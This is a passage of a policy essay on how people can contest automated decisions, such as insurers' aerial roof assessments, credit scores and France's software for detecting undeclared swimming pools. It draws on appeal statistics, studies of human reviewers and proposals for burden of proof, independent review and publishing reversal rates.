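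Colorado's benefits software contained more than 900 incorrect rules because programmers had mistranslated the regulations into code. A family that won a hearing could get its own payment corrected, but the faulty rule would keep producing wrong decisions for other families. Citron therefore proposed that officials take over part of the former role of hearings through quality control.

Marco Almada, who studies technology law, started from the GDPR's right to human intervention in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019). According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), he argued that a contestable system must at least let users and third parties effectively seek a person's intervention. He also wanted people to be able to intervene while a system is still being developed, which he called "contestability by design". For homeowners, that might mean a say in whether software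 that assesses roofs should count harmless stains.

Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, considered it too weak to read the same law as requiring only human intervention. The law lists the right to contest a decision separately. If a bank employee opened OQ's file, looked at the score and confirmed the refusal, a person would have intervened without answering her argument that people with mortgages like hers rarely default.

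Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, list four things a patient needs to know to contest a diagnosis that involved AI: the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how the system and the doctors divided the work. A homeowner could use the same list, and from the last item she would learn whether anyone had looked at her picture. But the list works best when both sides want the same thing. A doctor usually has no reason to defend a wrong diagnosis, while an insurer may be glad to lose the customer.

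Alfrink (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, lists five features for a contestable system: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, a way to request intervention, and tools for scrutiny, which would let outsiders examine the system even if nobody had appealed. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had validated this framework and that it gives practitioners few examples to follow.

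Two American law professors, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argued in 2021 for an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those of private companies. They compared four existing schemes, which differ in how closely the law prescribes the procedure and the grounds for winning:

| Scheme | Procedure | Grounds for winning | While the dispute is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | Almost nothing specified | Not specified | Not specified |
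| US credit card bills | Detailed, with deadlines | Listed billing errors | The customer can withhold the disputed amount |
| US online copyright complaints | Detailed, with deadlines | Removal by mistake or misidentification | The material stays offline |
| EU requests to remove search results | Mostly left to the search engine | Privacy outweighs the public interest | The result usually stays up |

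The credit card scheme is the most useful model for disputing a wrong record. The customer has 60 days to write to the card issuer, which then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to correct the bill or explain why it is right. In the meantime, the issuer cannot try to collect the disputed amount or report it as overdue. But a billing error is a narrow question of fact, as is whether a photograph shows the wrong house. It is harder to write a list of errors that would cover OQ's complaint about her comparison group.

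### Who should bring the challenge?

Most of the Australian policy submissions that *Conceptualising Contestability* analyzed treated contesting a decision as appealing it afterward. US proposals on AI have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments instead of individual rights. Kaminski and Urban wanted individual rights as well as measures of that kind. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri later called for group rights to contest AI systems.

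Whether an individual appeal or an audit works better depends on the mistake. Only the owner knows that she replaced her roof last spring, and an audit of the software's average accuracy would not reveal an error about her roof. But if the software misreads solar panels on 1,000 houses, each owner sees only her own result and can't know about the others. If 115 of them appeal and win, the other 885 still lose their policies unless the insurer has to search for the same mistake elsewhere after the first few reversals.

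A duty to search for other errors would make individual appeals useful to people who never appeal. Someone would have to enforce it, because an insurer has little reason to look for its own errors. A regulator could do that, or a consumer group with its own right to bring challenges.

### How few people appeal

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare, though these figures do not concern imagery. The plans require doctors to get approval before certain treatments, and insurers must report how often they refuse approval and what happens after a refusal.

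Medicare Advantage plans denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials (about 470,000), and the plans at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of those (about 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials.

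As with roof notices, the appeals alone do not give the error rate. It could be anywhere from about 9 percent of all denials, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 81 percent, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. Even if only one in ten unappealed denials was wrong, another 360,000 patients would have been wrongly denied, nearly as many as won their appeals. KFF also notes that a denial can be reversed because the first request lacked documents, not because the reviewer misjudged it.

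In the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the two sides put the reversal rate for disability benefits decisions at 58.6 percent and 3.3 percent because they counted different decisions.

People don't appeal for various reasons. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 social media users had not appealed when a platform acted against them. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect an answer. In a 2016 study of copyright complaints, Urban and two colleagues judged nearly 30 percent of the complaints questionable, yet online services said that users rarely objected.

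A better appeal form may not be enough. In a large online experiment reported in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways of appealing a social media platform's moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people feel more in control or see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. Many participants wrote about more than their own case, objecting to the platform's goals, its inconsistency, or the use of automation. An appeal that can only confirm or reverse one decision cannot address those complaints.

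In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people considered loan decisions. Being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made the information seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did either. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) cites this work as evidence that contestability can affect whether people see AI as fair. However, the experiment measured opinions, and an appeal can seem fair without correcting a wrong decision.

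### Why human reviewers miss mistakes

Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that a nominal human check can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, participants used a risk score to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants. They could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

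An underwriter checking roofs has the same difficulty, and she rarely gets feedback. If she confirms a wrong flag and the owner buys another policy, she never learns of the mistake. After a few thousand cases, she may reasonably believe that she and the software are nearly always right.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before making any decisions with the algorithm. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues for continuous assessment, because untested oversight could leave people worse off.

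An insurer could run a simple test of a reviewer by mixing 100 flags that house inspections have shown to be wrong into her normal work and counting how many she catches. If she catches 30, the insurer should not rely on her as the main safeguard.

The reviewer's position matters as well as her skill. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An employee who can recommend reversing a decision but not order it lacks authority, and one with 90 seconds per file lacks capacity.

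Independence may explain part of a pattern in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The figures are for 2025 and cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, so they do not continue the 2024 series:

| Type of plan | Appealed denials reversed | Independent review if the insurer upholds the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Automatic |
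| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 47% | Not automatic |
| Federal Affordable Care Act marketplace | 43% | Not automatic |

The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers review appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them next. The plans being compared also differ in their patients and in the services that need approval, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from outside review. Still, it suggests that outside review could be an inexpensive improvement, since it may influence cases the reviewer never sees.

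### Swimming pools in France

A French program shows that human checks can catch most of a machine's errors under the right conditions. The tax authority (DGFiP) uses software to find undeclared swimming pools by tracing pools on public aerial photographs and comparing them with tax and planning records. An official checks every mismatch before the authority writes to ask the owner to declare the pool. In 2023 owners had 30 days to do so, according to Echo du Mardi's *Les Impôts préviennent les propriétaires gardois de piscine non-déclarée* (2023).

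The authority told two members of the National Assembly that more than 60 percent of the software's detections are wrong (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025, *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*). The software has mistaken farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools or roofs, and has assigned pools to a neighbor whose house was closer than the owner's. The authority deliberately chose a setting with many false alarms, because software with fewer would also have missed more untaxed pools. That choice is reasonable when a false alarm takes up a few minutes of an official's time, but it would be a poor one if each false alarm produced a tax bill.

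DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* reports that in a trial in nine *départements*, more than 94 percent of the owners confirmed that their pool was taxable. The two figures give a rough idea of what share of the errors officials caught. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 detections were wrong and officials approved all 400 correct ones. If 94 percent of their letters were right, they sent about 425, 25 of them wrong, and so caught about 96 percent of the errors. In the roof example, a reviewer would have to catch 93 percent of the errors to bring the share of wrong notices down to 5 percent.

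The estimate may overstate how well the officials' check worked, because some owners may have confirmed a pool to avoid trouble and the 60 percent figure may not apply to the trial. According to ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, a union official put the errors in the test phase at three to four pools in ten. If she meant errors that remained after the officials' check, the check worked much less well than the authority's figures imply.

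Pools are also easier to check than roofs. At the 25-centimeter resolution of the French photographs, a pool of 8 by 4 meters covers 512 pixels, while a missing shingle tab would cover less than one. The official can compare the picture with the owner's declarations, and a pool rarely disappears between flights, which are up to three years apart.

Even so, the picture could not settle every case, because a pool is taxable if its owner cannot move it without demolishing it, and that is hard to see from the air. Pirès Beaune and Amiel note that officials often have to discuss this with the owner. The program now covers structures such as verandas and garden sheds, with fines of up to €6,000 per square meter, according to The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*. Sheds will probably be harder to identify, and confirming one by mistake costs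 more.

### Asking before deciding

The authority reported that 20,356 pools became taxable in the trial. If their owners were 94 percent of those who received letters, about 1,300 others were asked about a pool that turned out not to be taxable. They could explain this before paying anything, and nobody had to file an appeal or admit to a wrong decision.

US insurers could do the same with a short message: "Our picture from March 2025 shows dark patches on your roof. Have you replaced or cleaned it since?" Georgia's and Indiana's laws on aerial images let the owner respond only after the insurer has decided to drop her. By then an employee has signed off on the decision, and she has to persuade the company to reverse it.

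In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a hearing, partly because the agency first had to tell the recipient its reasons, let him see the file, and let him send more evidence.

A challenge procedure also needs a rule on whether coverage or payments continue during the dispute. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare, because a family without other income cannot wait for a later correction. Maine makes insurers keep a policy in force until a hearing ends. Companies object that people will appeal just to gain time.

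For home insurance, that delay costs the insurer fairly little. Suppose a typical sound roof costs an insurer $1,500 a year in claims, and a poor one costs 60 percent more, the difference Verisk reports. A 60-day extension then costs the insurer about $150 extra for each poor roof and nothing for a sound one, because the owner keeps paying her premium. An owner who wrongly loses her cover could face the full cost of a fire.

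The same rule does little for a first-time applicant, because she has nothing to continue. An employer could hold a vacancy open for a few days while a finalist disputes her background report, but not for everyone whom software ranked below the cutoff. Those applicants need a chance to check their records before the software ranks them.

### Evidence and the burden of proof

In most of the American roof disputes, the owner paid for the inspection. This deters people with little money, however good their case. If the insurer had to pay, it could spread the cost across all its customers, and each would pay little. The invented insurer that screened 100,000 houses sent 5,040 notices. If owners disputed them as often as Medicare Advantage patients dispute denials, there would be about 580 inspections. At $200 each, they would add $1.16 to the average policy. If every owner disputed the notice,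 the inspections would add about $10.

The insurer could ask owners who turn out to be wrong to repay the $200. That would discourage hopeless disputes, but also owners who aren't sure what a roofer will find. Credit report disputes in the United States are free, and a free first inspection seems the better rule for homes too.

The burden of proof matters when the evidence remains unclear. In the same example, 71 percent of the notices (3,600 of 5,040) were correct. If an insurer could win by arguing that any flagged roof is therefore probably bad, every flagged owner with a sound roof would lose. So the insurer should have to produce evidence about the particular house, such as a sharp, recent image or an inspector's report. It is still fair to ask the owner for things only she has, such as the roofer's invoice, but she shouldn't lose merely because she has thrown it away.

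A reviewer also needs to know what evidence should change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds that should lead a company to reverse itself by its own standards:

- **Wrong facts.** The person proves that an entry is false, and the model would have approved her with the correct one. To find out, she needs to be able to run the model on alternative data. A company that rejected this evidence would be doubting its own model.
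- **Facts the model ignored.** A student accused of cheating might show her professor earlier drafts or a file's version history. A person deciding the case would consider them, but a model with a fixed list of inputs cannot.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** A company's choice of model depends partly on arbitrary settings, such as the random numbers used in training.

Disagreement among models can be used to estimate the minimum chance that a decision is wrong. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that perform equally well, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on the right answer for someone with her data, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her file is accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

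Freiesleben and colleagues want companies to report this figure to the person. It would have helped OQ more than another description of SCHUFA's method, since she could not have found it in her own file. But a split of 70 to 30 doesn't show that she should get the loan. It is a better reason for someone to review further evidence, such as her mortgage payments, than to reverse the refusal automatically.

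### Publishing the reversals

A company that publishes how often it reverses its decisions gives regulators and customers a way to spot a bad system, but the figures have to include the number of appeals. Under US rules that took effect with the 2025 data, health insurers must post the percentage of denials they reversed on appeal, but not how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports 0 percent may have rejected every appeal or received none, as KFF notes. Insurers also don't have to give the reasons or the type of treatment.

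For roofs, a useful table would show the number of notices, disputes and reversals, the reason for each reversal, and the company that supplied the image or grade. If most reversals involved one supplier's pictures, other insurers could stop relying on them. France has published the number of newly taxed pools in each *département* of the trial, but Pirès Beaune and Amiel still had to ask for the rate of false detections. They recommend that the government report to Parliament on the program.

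Publishing reversal rates can tempt an insurer to turn down good appeals, because doing so lowers its rate. An outside reviewer reduces that temptation. So does counting corrections made before a decision separately from those made after it, which gives an insurer credit for asking the person before it decides.

### Gaming, cost, secrecy and the freedom to refuse

Companies worry that people who learn how a system works will cheat it. A homeowner could send a photograph of her neighbor's roof, or remove the moss from a picture of her own with an image generator, and a reviewer may not notice. Insurers should therefore inspect the house when a lot depends on the picture, and accept invoices or a roofer's report that they can verify with a phone call. The risk of cheating is a weak reason to hide the insurer's own photograph, because the owner would learn very little from it about how to fool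 the software. Unlimited access to the model would be riskier, since she could search for the easiest change that gets her approved. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting her test only a limited set of relevant inputs, which would also make such a search harder.

The most common objection to challenge procedures is their cost. An article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, warns that reviewing algorithmic decisions could be far too much work for a team of people, and recommends designing systems to be contestable from the start. The low rate of appeals suggests that most companies could afford reviews today. Better notices should raise that rate, and language models that can write an appeal in seconds will too.

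Software could handle some of the extra work. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* describes systems that would explain their decisions, assess people's objections and revise themselves. Software could easily compare the date on an invoice with the date of a photograph and withdraw the notice if the roof is newer. It should be allowed to decide in the owner's favor but not against her, because it may make the same mistakes as the software that graded the roof. Checking cases in advance need not make a program unprofitable either. France expected about €40 million in extra tax revenue for 2024 from its pool searches, which had a total budget of about €35 million, even though an official checks every case.

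Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a photograph of someone's house, a court judgment or a job title. These reveal nothing about a formula, and a person needs them to find a wrong record. Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the figures that OQ would need to argue about her comparison group, or to refuse repeated queries to a model. A court or regulator can examine such material in private, as the EU's Court of Justice allows. That protects the secret, but the person then depends on someone else to notice the mistake.

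Constitutional due process binds governments, and Citron's argument was about public agencies. Private companies can also object that they are free to choose their customers, though US law already limits this freedom in credit reporting, card billing and, in some states, insurance. A right to contest a photograph only prevents an insurer from dropping a house with a sound roof because of a mistake, and the insurer can still refuse to cover one with a failing roof. A company that wants to price risk accurately should also want to avoid such mistakes.

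Companies could get around a right to challenge AI judgments by putting a waiver in the insurance policy or job application. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues against letting people sign away these protections, especially vulnerable people who have little choice. Someone who needs insurance to keep her mortgage is in a similar position.

The case is harder when an insurer wants to leave a region and uses the roof as an excuse. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, but an insurer that only wants fewer customers has little reason to negotiate. The owner then needs an outside rule, such as Maine's. Insurers that find it hard to drop customers may accept fewer new ones or charge more. A state can reduce that risk by letting insurers withdraw openly, with long notice, so that they don't need to find fault with people's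 roofs.
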